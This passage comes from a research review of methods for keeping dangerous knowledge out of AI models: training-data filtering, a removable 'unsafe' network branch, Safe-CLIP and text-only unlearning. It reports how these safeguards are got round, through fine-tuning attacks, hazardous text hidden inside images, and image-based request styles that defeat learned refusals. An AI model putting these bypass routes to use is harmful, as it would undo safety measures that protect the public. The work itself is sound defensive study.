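All four filters lowered the completion score to roughly the level of guessing, with no clear loss of general ability. On the multiple-choice version, they removed only a third to a half of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing. Some of the remaining lead may come from test-taking tricks that the researchers failed to screen out. The differences between the four filters are small enough to be due to chance.

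The test probably favours the filter because the blocklist came from the same collection of papers as the WMDP-Bio questions. A developer who knew less precisely which facts to remove would probably do worse.

### Resistance to retraining

That overlap makes the filtered models' resistance to retraining more impressive, because the simulated attacker also had the right papers. The researchers fine-tuned the filtered models on these papers for 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens, which took about 17 hours on two processors. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much retraining as models whose safeguards were added after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid one of those safeguards but did not raise the filtered models' scores.

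Image generators were much easier to retrain. In Creţu and colleagues' tests, 200 pictures were enough to teach a generator a new Pokémon. One likely reason is that a Pokémon is a single visual concept, while WMDP-Bio covers hundreds of facts that a model has to learn more or less one by one.

305 million tokens is only about 0.06% of what the models saw in training. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning could probably run thousands. They expect good data to be harder to obtain than computing power, and note that creating the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000. That figure is only a rough guide to the cost of obtaining data, because someone with access to a scientific library might find it cheaper to collect papers than to write a benchmark.

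### Dangerous information in the prompt

Filtering did not stop the models from using information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, then tested the models with and without the relevant abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract, so they could still understand a passage containing facts they lacked.

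This matters more now that many models can search the web. O'Brien and colleagues note that a person who can find a passage can also read it without the model's help, so the model may add little. A model may add more if it is good enough to explain a difficult paper to a beginner or combine several papers. Circuit breaking, a safeguard added after training, made the models worse at using the abstracts, but every combination of defences failed when the researchers fine-tuned a model and also gave it the abstract.

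The models were also small by current standards, were not trained as chatbots, and could not take images as input. O'Brien and colleagues list multimodal models as future work. The tests measured factual knowledge, not the ability to carry out a project.

### Other text filters have had mixed results

Anthropic got a smaller effect by filtering out information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) report that the filter lowered a model's accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed a third of the model's lead over guessing. Scores on general knowledge, prose, code, mathematics and harmless science did not drop significantly. The researchers did not test whether fine-tuning would restore the knowledge.

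Chen and colleagues' comparison of classifiers also shows how hard it is to choose a filter before training a model. On artificial test documents, the best classifier was a large language model with written instructions about what counts as harmful. It took too much computation to run on the whole collection, so the researchers used it as a second check on documents that a smaller classifier had flagged. This two-step filter did not reduce the trained model's harmful knowledge score, which rose slightly. The smaller classifier alone worked better. The researchers suspect the artificial documents were too unlike real web pages.

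OpenAI's result for gpt-oss, an open model released in August 2025, was more discouraging. OpenAI reused its weapons-related filters from GPT-4o and also cut several biology datasets roughly in half, according to Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut in this way. The two did about equally well on biology, and the researchers concluded that filtering "did not lead to easy wins". But the comparison mainly tests the halving, since they do not say that o4-mini was trained without the weapons filters. Most of the facts may still appear in the half that was kept, so this is weak evidence against a filter that tries to remove all of them.

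#### Removing words instead of documents

Dangerous passages can appear in mostly harmless documents, so Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to remove it while keeping general knowledge of biology. Their models ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters.

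They express the effect as a slowdown in learning,

$$S = \frac{C}{C_0(\ell)}$$

where $C$ is the computation spent on training the filtered model, $\ell$ is its prediction error on medical text, and $C_0(\ell)$ is the computation that an unfiltered model needs to reach the same error. For the largest models, $S$ was about 30 when the researchers removed whole documents and over 7,000 when they removed tokens. Models trained with either kind of filter scored close to guessing on two sets of medical exam questions.

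The figure of 7,000 is uncertain. The models span only about two orders of magnitude in computation, so the researchers must have extended the unfiltered models' trend well below the smallest model they trained. It is clearer that both kinds of filtering became more effective as models grew, although Rathi and Radford warn that this could reverse if very large models can learn from the few examples that a filter misses.

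Their retraining results are less favourable to document filters than those in *Deep Ignorance*. They measured how many medical tokens it took to return a model to the unfiltered model's level. At 1.8 billion parameters, a model trained on filtered documents needed only 1.5 times as many tokens as one treated with a standard unlearning method, while a model trained with individual tokens removed needed 13 times as many. The two studies do not contradict each other, because they used different topics, filters, safeguards and measures of success. But they show that a document filter will not always be ten times as durable as the alternatives.

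Filtering can also be a starting point for stronger methods. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered out medical text and also trained a 1-billion-parameter model against medical knowledge at intervals during pre-training. Restoring the knowledge then took over 20 times as many tokens as after filtering alone.

### Why technical facts may be easier to remove

A specific technical fact usually appears in a small share of documents, often beside unusual words. *Deep Ignorance* relied on this pattern when it used only a word list to clear over 90% of documents. *Position* (2026), a paper on how governments could misuse alignment methods for censorship, likewise argues that simple tools such as keyword matching can remove particular facts or events more easily than abstract ideas or viewpoints, which require a filter that uses a language model.

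Facts are also hard to deduce from other material. An image generator may be able to assemble a violent scene from harmless parts, but a language model that has read a biology textbook cannot easily deduce the result of a particular experiment. The residual unsafe rate that Friedrich and colleagues found after filtering images may therefore have no close equivalent for isolated facts, though a model that reasons well enough could presumably reconstruct some of them.

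Filtering can affect behaviour differently from knowledge. Earlier studies that filtered toxic text sometimes produced models that were easier to provoke into harmful answers after safety training. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a model can pick up rudeness or willingness to help with a crime from almost anywhere, because neither requires precise knowledge. They also suspect that some exposure to bad behaviour may help a model learn to avoid it. Rathi and Radford suggest that a model trained without medical text can learn to refuse medical questions because they contain words it has barely seen, whereas toxic text uses ordinary words that the model can't recognise as unfamiliar. In their tests, models trained with token removal learned to refuse medical questions about twice as reliably as the unfiltered model.

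The advantage shrinks when the dangerous facts belong to a field that the developer wants to keep. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) points out that hazardous and harmless science share vocabulary, concepts and chains of cause and effect, which keyword filters cannot separate. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence and concludes that filtering out whole fields of science or engineering seems to have lasting effects, while filtering out niche scientific topics does not. It leaves open whether filtering can separate closely linked skills such as attacking and defending computer systems. The difference between broad and narrow filtering fits the results above, where Rathi and Radford saw a very large effect from removing all of medicine, while Chen and colleagues targeted specifically harmful content and removed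 only a third of the model's lead over guessing.

Filtering the training data of biological sequence models is an extreme case of removing a whole category. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), the developers of Evo 2 left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, and the developers of ESM3-open left out many viral proteins. Fine-tuning Evo 2 on the missing genomes improved some of the abilities its developers had tried to prevent. Nobody knows how well Evo 2 would have done without the filter, so this result does not show how much protection the filter gave.

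### What developers disclose

AI companies have published little about whether their largest models' training data was filtered this way. Stella Biderman, one of the *Deep Ignorance* researchers, told Fortune (2025) that the companies are "incredibly secretive" about pre-training. OpenAI was more specific about gpt-oss, stating in its documentation that the model was trained only on text and that the filters targeted hazardous biosecurity knowledge in particular.

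Newer documents are vaguer. The data section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has one sentence on filtering, which gives reducing personal information as the only purpose. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 mentions "deduplication and classification" but doesn't explain what the classifiers look for. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filters for explicit material and personal data, and leaves detection of individual harms to future versions. Developers may filter more than they disclose, but outsiders cannot tell which technical subjects they remove or how much their filters miss.

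OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure under the EU's AI Act, lists over 10 trillion tokens of text and over 1 billion images, including diagrams and "text-bearing images". OpenAI filtered both the text and the images for safety, but the summary does not say whether the image filters read the words in a picture.

### Text inside images

No published experiment appears to have filtered dangerous knowledge out of a language model's text and then trained the model on images. Casper and colleagues list extending data filters across modalities as an open problem. The claim that images could reintroduce the filtered knowledge is therefore an inference from related results, and the size of the effect is unknown.

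Suppose a developer removes every text document about a dangerous technique, then trains a model on a web collection that includes a photographed slide about it. The text filter passes the slide's caption, "Lecture 6, slide 12", because it contains no blocked terms. An image filter for nudity or violence also passes the slide, because it shows only writing. A vision-language model that has learned to read text in images is then exposed to the technique during training.

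How much the model learns from the slide depends on the training task. If it must transcribe the slide, the dangerous words are in the answer, and a text filter could catch them if the developer runs it on that data. If it must only produce the caption, it reads the slide but never has to reproduce it. Rathi and Radford's experiment offers a rough analogy. Some of their models read medical tokens but were not trained to predict them, while others had those tokens replaced with a blank marker. Medical ability was about four times as hard to restore in the second group, which suggests that a model can learn something from text it only reads. A unified model such as Chameleon, which also learns to predict image tokens, would get direct practice at reproducing the slide.

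A model can also express only part of what it learns from pictures in words. Printed text in a picture might transfer better than a face, because the model can read it as words, but SenseNova-U1's failure with jersey numbers shows this is not guaranteed.

#### How much would have to get through?

A few stray slides probably would not undo the effect of filtering. O'Brien and colleagues' models resisted training on 305 million tokens of text about the topics the test covered, or about 600,000 pages at roughly 500 tokens a page. Even if a model learned as much from a picture of a page as from its text, a few slides would fall far short of that amount.

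But 600,000 pages would make up only 0.06% of a collection of 1 billion images, and developers want scanned papers and lecture slides for teaching a model to read documents. Larger models may also need fewer examples. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, picked up basic French from short quotations in English documents. They also found that when a filter is already accurate, even a small rise in its error rate makes it much less effective. Friedrich and colleagues found a similar pattern for images, with the first unsafe examples doing the most damage. Images that a text filter doesn't read may therefore undermine an excellent filter more than a weaker one.

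Developers could catch text inside images by extracting it with text-recognition software and running the same filter on it. This should work for clean scans and slides, but it would work less well for diagrams that convey a process through arrows and shapes with only a few labels. It also requires processing every image.

#### Image encoders and photographs in the prompt

A model's image encoder can also bring in knowledge from outside the filtered data. *SafeR-CLIP* (2025) notes that developers have trained vision-language models on large, uncurated web collections such as LAION-5B, and argues that filtering that much data before training is computationally infeasible. If a developer attaches an encoder trained this way to a filtered language model, the text filter does not change what the encoder already recognises.

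For technical knowledge, the image encoder is probably a smaller problem than text inside images. An encoder trained on short captions may learn what laboratory equipment looks like and which words go with it, but those captions rarely explain a procedure. Venhoff and colleagues' results suggest that much of the recall of facts about a picture happens in the language component, so a model with a filtered language component might recognise the equipment without recalling anything dangerous about it. The encoder matters more for concepts that are mainly visual, such as nudity or an extremist symbol.

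Image input also widens the gap that *Deep Ignorance* found with abstracts in the prompt. A user could photograph a page and ask about it, and a safety check applied only to the typed question would miss the passage. OpenAI tests GPT-6 Astra on disallowed requests that combine text and images, and reports generally safer responses than from its predecessor. Those tests don't measure whether the model could use what is on the page.

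Researchers could use the public *Deep Ignorance* models to test directly whether a model can learn filtered knowledge from images during training. They could attach the same image encoder to a filtered and an unfiltered model, train one copy of each on ordinary pictures and another on pictures that include scans of the removed papers, and then repeat the written WMDP-Bio questions. If the scans raised the filtered model's score and the ordinary pictures did not, the knowledge must have come from the scans.

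## Do other ways of removing a concept work better across modalities?

Some other methods work better across modalities, though none blocks every route to a concept. Rajan and colleagues let an image generator learn from unsafe pictures, but directed what it learned about the unsafe concepts into one part of the network, then removed that part. Across 11 restricted categories, this cut the share of requests that produced restricted images from 29% to 1.6%. Leaving the unsafe pictures out of training cut that share to 0.1% but made the model's other pictures worse. Methods that change a model after training need less compute. One of these, text-only unlearning, can stop a vision-language model from answering many harmful requests that arrive as images, but it does so largely by teaching the model to refuse, and a different style of image can get past the refusals.

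### A branch that the developer can remove

Deleting a photograph of a rifle on sand also removes what a model could learn from it about how sand looks and how light falls on metal. To keep that information, Rajan and colleagues split every training caption in two. "A dark assault rifle resting on sand" becomes an unsafe part, "An assault rifle", and a shared part, "A dark object resting on sand". They split safe captions the same way, so a caption about a brown Chihuahua on grass becomes "A Chihuahua" and "A brown object standing on grass".

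The two parts then go to different attention branches. Attention is the operation through which each region of an unfinished picture draws on the relevant words of the prompt. An ordinary generator has one set of attention parameters in each layer, whereas a Pristine model has three: shared, safe and unsafe. The text encoder processes each part of the caption separately, so the shared branch never receives the word "rifle". For each training picture, the network adds together the results of two branches:

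$$x' = x + \Delta x_{\text{shared}} + \Delta x_{m}$$

Here $x$ is the network's current representation of the picture, $\Delta x_{\text{shared}}$ is the change the shared branch makes to it, and $\Delta x_{m}$ is the change the unsafe branch makes for an unsafe picture or the safe branch makes for a safe one.

The training objective doesn't explicitly separate unsafe knowledge from safe knowledge. But only the unsafe branch receives the rifle's name, so the link between the name and the shape should form there. After training, the developer removes that branch. Later requests for a gun go through the safe branch, which has not learned to draw one. The model tends to draw something safe instead, such as a dog.

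A small experiment with handwritten digits illustrates the idea, treating 0 to 4 as safe and 5 to 9 as unsafe. The training images showed the safe digits only in thin strokes, but the unsafe ones in both thin and thick strokes. For "a thick digit 9", the unsafe branch received "a digit 9" and the shared branch received "a thick digit". The shared branch could learn about thick strokes from the unsafe digits without receiving their names. After the unsafe branch was removed, the model could draw a thick 4, which was not in its training images, but not a 9. Here the model benefits from the same ability to combine parts that lets a filtered generator rebuild an unsafe concept.

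#### Results on ImageNet

The main test used the ImageNet split described earlier, in which only the dog-related classes counted as safe. The table gives results for the newer of two model designs.

| Measure | Safe images only | Pristine | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe objects drawn when named | 0% | 0% | 56% |
| Safe objects drawn when named | 79% | 91% | 83% |
| Match between safe pictures and their full prompts | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
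| Distance from real safe photographs (lower is better) | 8.23 | 7.32 | 6.68 |

Pristine matched safe-only training on the name test and recovered much of the lost quality. Its extra parameters do not explain the gain, because a safe-only model with about as many parameters was no better than the smaller one. The benefit was larger when the safe set was 150 random classes. Safe-only training then scored 0.33 on prompt match, compared with 0.64 for Pristine and 0.69 for training on everything.

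Prompts that described an unsafe object without naming it produced the object 6.2% of the time, about a fifth of the rate for the model whose captions only lacked the names. Two automated methods for finding adversarial prompts succeeded 3.9% and 2.3% of the time, compared with 1.7% for a safe-only model.

Having a removable module may matter more than splitting the captions. In a simpler version, the researchers left captions whole and used an extra module only for unsafe pictures. After they removed the module, the model drew 1% of the unsafe objects and 85% of the safe ones from their names. These results were only a little worse than the full method's.

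#### Results on web pictures

The researchers then used CC12M, a collection of about 12 million captioned web images. They restricted 11 categories, including firearms, bladed weapons, children, copyrighted characters, and harmless ones such as dogs and jeans. A vision-language model found at least one of these categories in 38% of the image-caption pairs. The researchers dropped the safe branch for this test because a web picture often has no single main subject. Instead, they sent the whole caption of every safe picture to the shared branch.

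| Training | Restricted thing drawn on request | DPG-Bench (quality) | PRISM-Bench (quality) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe images only | 0.11% | 79.30 | 4.79 |
| Pristine | 1.63% | 82.31 | 5.02 |
| All images | 29.06% | 84.21 | 5.59 |

Each of the 2,695 prompts produced one picture, so these rates correspond to about 3 restricted pictures with deletion, 44 with Pristine and 783 with ordinary training. Pristine was therefore far safer than ordinary training, but it produced about 15 times as many restricted pictures as deletion. In return, it recovered about 60% of the lost quality on one benchmark and under 30% on the other. The judge, another vision-language model, counted only definite cases, so all three rates could be somewhat low.

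38% is also an unusually large share of a dataset to delete. Friedrich and colleagues removed only 1.2% of their images and saw no measurable drop in quality, so Pristine may have little advantage over deletion when the concept is rare. The 11 categories don't include nudity or violence, and a violent scene often has no single name to send to the unsafe branch.

Like filtering, the method has the weakness that someone must identify the unsafe pictures before training. If the tagging model misses a picture of a pistol, the picture counts as safe, and its full caption goes to the branch that the developer keeps. The tagger uses both image and caption, which helps, but even the best combined detector in Creţu and colleagues' benchmark missed 6% of the images of children. Rajan and colleagues did not vary the tagger's error rate, so the damage from missed pictures is unknown.

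The developer must also keep other people from getting the removed branch. With the unsafe branch back in place, the ImageNet model drew 62% of unsafe objects from their names, slightly more than the model with ordinary training. The researchers did not test whether brief retraining would restore the concepts without the branch. Brief retraining undid most of Creţu and colleagues' filtering.

### Moving unsafe inputs to safe places

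*Safe-CLIP* (Poppi, Poppi and colleagues, 2023), an older method, changes CLIP's shared space for pictures and captions, which many other systems rely on. It treats both modalities at once. A language model rewrote captions of ordinary photographs to include unsafe content from 20 categories, such as violence, nudity and drug use, and an image generator then made pictures from the unsafe captions. This gave 165,000 sets, each with a safe caption $t$, a safe picture $v$, an unsafe caption $t^*$ and an unsafe picture $v^*$.

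Let $T_0$ and $V_0$ be CLIP's original caption and image encoders, and $T$ and $V$ the versions after fine-tuning. The training aims for

$$T(t^*)\approx T_0(t),\qquad V(v^*)\approx V_0(v),\qquad T(t)\approx T_0(t),\qquad V(v)\approx V_0(v).$$

The first two conditions move unsafe captions and pictures to where their safe counterparts used to be. The last two keep safe material where it was, so that other systems can use the new encoders without retraining. Other terms work across modalities, for example by pulling an unsafe caption towards the matching safe picture.

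Safe-CLIP reduced unsafe output in both text-to-image and image-to-text generation. Using its text encoder in Stable Diffusion 1.4 cut the share of unsafe images from 26.2% to 3.6% on test prompts made in the same way as the training captions. On I2P, which contains real users' prompts, the drop was smaller, from 35.7% to 22.2%, so some of the effect depends on prompts resembling the training data. Using its image encoder in LLaVA cut the share of unsafe descriptions of one set of explicit images from 62.6% to 26.7%. A Safe-CLIP text encoder also lowered the residual unsafe rate in Friedrich and colleagues' experiment.

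Poppi and colleagues also tested a CLIP model trained on DataComp, a web collection already filtered for NSFW content. Given a sexual caption and a mixture of explicit and ordinary pictures, it returned an explicit one as the best match 55.6% of the time, compared with 57.1% for the original CLIP and 8.4% for Safe-CLIP. With captions and pictures about other harms, such as violence, the model trained on filtered data did worse than the original (64.0% against 47.8%). The two models' training data differed in many other ways, so this comparison does not measure the filter's effect, but it does show that the filter did not stop the model from connecting unsafe words with unsafe pictures.

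#### Less safe on safe inputs

D'Incà, Peruzzo and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Vision-Language Models via Unsafe Weights Manipulation*, found that, as a side effect, Safe-CLIP is much worse than the original CLIP at matching safe captions to safe pictures. They tested whether each model matched a caption more closely to the safe or the unsafe version of a picture. For safe captions, the safe picture was the closer match 73.1% of the time with the original CLIP and 50.1% with Safe-CLIP, which is about chance. For unsafe captions, Safe-CLIP did better, but the safe picture was still the closer match only 19.0% of the time, compared with 5.2% for the original. Average accuracy on 17 image-recognition datasets fell from 72.7% with the original CLIP to 54.2% with Safe-CLIP.

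D'Incà and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning made the model forget useful knowledge. The training goal may also contribute to the problem. If training moves an unsafe picture next to its safe counterpart, a safe caption ends up about equally close to both. An image search engine built on Safe-CLIP could then return a violent picture for an innocent query. Stable Diffusion uses only the caption encoder, so this failure matters less there.

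The paper's own method needs no training. It finds the weights that respond much more strongly to unsafe content than to safe content and reverses their sign. The changed model ranked the safe picture higher for 71.2% of safe captions and kept an average recognition accuracy of 61.3%. But it ranked the safe picture higher for only 11.7% of unsafe captions, so it protects less than Safe-CLIP, though it preserves more of CLIP's knowledge.

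### Unlearning with text alone

Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment*, asked whether retraining the language model inside a vision-language model on text alone would also protect against harmful requests that use images. They minimised

$$\mathcal{L} = -0.5\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{harm}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{refuse}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{keep}}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{harm}}$ is the model's error in predicting a harmful answer, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{refuse}}$ is its error in predicting a refusal to the same request, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{keep}}$ measures how far its answers to ordinary questions drift from the original model's. The minus sign means that training makes harmful answers less likely.

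On LLaVA-1.5, unlearning with text alone cut the share of responses that a safety classifier judged harmful from 37.5% to 1.8% on one set of attacks combining images and text, and from 75.7% to 7.5% on another. Unlearning with image-and-text examples left these rates at 21.0% and 28.5%. Chakraborty and colleagues concluded that adding images brings no benefit. But their image examples came from FigStep, a small set of harmful requests written as text in images, and they attribute the weaker result to FigStep's narrow coverage. The comparison therefore does not show that text works better than images when both cover the same harms.

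#### Four experiments in both directions

*One Modality to Forget Them All* (Balaji, Ren and colleagues, 2026) applied the same loss to LLaVA-1.5, InstructBLIP and IDEFICS, three vision-language models that connect images to language in different ways.

In one experiment, researchers trained models to unlearn harmful text and tested them on FigStep's pictures of written requests. In another, they used harmful images for the unlearning and tested the models with text. No suitable test existed for that direction, so they wrote six text requests for each of 12 concepts from the image data, such as explosives and firearms. These 72 requests included blunt questions, academic questions, scenes for a novel and unfinished sentences. A third experiment compared unlearning in different parts of each model. Finally, they tested the models that had unlearned harmful text on 90 new pictures of written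 requests in 11 styles, including role play, foreign languages and altered spelling.

The table shows how often the models failed to refuse, measured by the absence of stock phrases such as "I cannot". Paired figures are the rates before and after unlearning.

| Model | Text unlearned, FigStep pictures | Images unlearned, 72 text probes | Text unlearned, 90 new pictures (after only) |
|---|---|---|---|
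| LLaVA-1.5 | 85.6% → 0.9% | 73.6% → 40.3% | 69.2% |
| InstructBLIP | 96.6% → 4.4% | 95.2% → 3.1% | 57.7% |
| IDEFICS | 92.6% → 0.0% | 100% → 31.9% | 64.4% |

Text unlearning carried over to pictures in all three models (first column), which agrees with the 2024 result. Image unlearning carried over to text almost fully in InstructBLIP but only partly in the other two. The last column is the most worrying, because the text-unlearned models that had refused nearly all of FigStep's pictures failed to refuse most of the new pictures.

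These rates overstate the harm, because an answer that only repeats the question seven times counts as not refusing but doesn't help anyone. A safety classifier judged 10 of LLaVA's 72 answers to the text probes harmful (13.9%), and between 16% and 39% of the three models' answers to the new pictures. But the classifier understates the harm, since it missed 74% of the answers after unlearning that human raters considered unsafe. The true rates are probably between the classifier's rates and the non-refusal rates. Balaji and colleagues give no rates for the new pictures before unlearning, so it is unclear how much of the original behaviour came back.

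The result for IDEFICS is also uncertain because it changed when the third experiment repeated image unlearning in the language model with the same data. This time the model failed to refuse only 4.2% of the text probes, compared with 31.9% before. Such a large difference between similar runs makes it hard to say how much the connection between image and language components matters. But in the third experiment, unlearning only in the image encoder or only in the connecting layers never made the models refuse more of the text probes.

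To improve transfer, Balaji and colleagues estimated which parts of the language model most affect behaviour in the other modality and applied unlearning only to those parts. According to the classifier, this cut LLaVA's harmful answers to the text probes from 10 to 1, and the other two models' to none. The classifier flagged no harmful answers to the 90 pictures from any of the three models. But the refusal results depended on how many parts they changed, and the best number differed between models. With the setting they recommend for InstructBLIP, the rate at which it failed to refuse the new pictures rose from 57.7% to 63.5%.

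### Why the unlearning results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from treating a refusal as evidence of forgetting. The loss used in both studies directly rewards refusing, so a model can learn to give fewer harmful answers while keeping the knowledge behind them. There is some evidence of this in LLaVA, which refused nearly all of FigStep's pictures after text unlearning, even though its internal representations of harmful images had hardly changed (their similarity to the original was 0.95 out of 1). Neither study ran the relearning test, which would have shown more clearly whether the knowledge remained.

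Studies that measure something other than refusal find weaker transfer. After unlearning on descriptions, Wen and colleagues' models could still name most of the people they had learned from pictures. In *Stochastic Meta-Unlearning*, Liu, Duan and colleagues (2026) trained vision-language models to classify memes, then made the language model unlearn a group of the memes using only their text. The language model often misclassified those memes when tested alone, but classified many correctly again once it was back in the full system and had the images as input.

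Liu and colleagues responded by preparing the model in advance. They repeatedly applied a few steps of text unlearning, tested the full system with images, and adjusted the starting point so that the next round of unlearning would carry over better to images. On one meme dataset, InternVL then classified 5.8% of the target memes correctly from text and 18.2% with images. It scored 83.4% on the memes it was supposed to remember. A model that had never seen the target memes would get many right by guessing or from general knowledge, so InternVL's scores on them, which are far below chance, suggest that it learned to give wrong or unusable answers and don't prove that it forgot the memes.

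How well removing a concept works across modalities also depends on the model's design. In a vision-language model, the same language model handles typed and photographed requests and writes the answers, so retraining it on text changes the component that answers both. In an image generator, retraining the text encoder leaves the separate drawing network unchanged. In a small example from *Unlearn in Context* (2026), a diffusion model still drew a concept with high probability after the researchers added noise to the prompt's vector. Weakening the model's response to one phrase therefore leaves many nearby inputs that could still produce the concept.

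So the success of text-only unlearning in LLaVA is no reason to expect it to work in Stable Diffusion. A unified model could behave either way depending on the task, as Janus-Pro did when it refused requests for feet but could still draw them.

Unlearning from a mix of image-and-text examples and text-only examples seems to work better than using either kind alone. *Words Before Pixels* replaced some of the images in LLaVA-1.5's unlearning data with written descriptions. Replacing every image could weaken the model's ability to base its answers on a picture. On a combined score for safety and usefulness, image-and-text examples got 0.524 and text-only examples got 0.575. A mixture chosen by how strongly each example affected the visual side of the model got 0.847. Choosing at random which images to replace got up to 0.826, so most of the gain comes from the mixture itself.

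### Costs, and use alongside filtering

Text-only unlearning takes the least computing time of these methods. Chakraborty and colleagues needed 2.2 hours on one processor, compared with 14.7 hours when they included images, and LLaVA-1.5 remained as accurate on ordinary questions about pictures. The effect on accuracy varies by model, though. In Balaji and colleagues' image-unlearning experiment, accuracy on such questions fell from 23.7% to 11.5% for IDEFICS but did not drop for InstructBLIP.

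Unlearning many visual concepts at once reduces quality much more. Rajan and colleagues applied four existing removal methods to an image generator that had learned all 1,000 ImageNet classes. After three of the methods, the generator could still draw between 24% and 30% of the 869 unsafe classes when prompted by name. The fourth, UCE, reduced this to 7%, but the score for how well safe images matched their prompts fell from 0.68 to 0.31. A Pristine model of the same design scored 0.63 and drew none of the unsafe classes when prompted by name.

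Pristine requires the developer to tag the data, split the captions and train a larger network before and during pre-training. In the ImageNet test, the network had 421 million parameters instead of 260 million. Adding the branches to a finished model and retraining it on all the data worked less well. That model no longer generated unsafe objects when prompts named them, but its pictures still covered 54% of the variety in the unsafe photographs, compared with 22% when the branches were there from the start.

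Pristine can replace filtering for some concepts and work beside it for others, since the same detector can sort pictures into those to delete and those to send to the removable unsafe branch. It can't be used for child sexual abuse imagery, because a developer cannot legally keep such pictures to train on. Deletion also makes more sense for concepts rare enough to lose without harming quality. For common ones, such as weapons or copyrighted characters, the removable branch could preserve more of what the model learns from the pictures.

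A safer encoder combines easily with filtering, since using both in Friedrich and colleagues' experiment gave roughly the sum of the two separate reductions. But the safer encoder is worse at general recognition, which is a reason to use it only where the system needs CLIP for a narrow purpose.

Developers can apply unlearning after any of these methods, and it is the only one that can deal with a concept they did not think of before training. It should not replace filtering in an open model, which anyone can retrain. None of the cross-modal unlearning studies has shown resistance to retraining comparable to that of O'Brien and colleagues' filtered language models.
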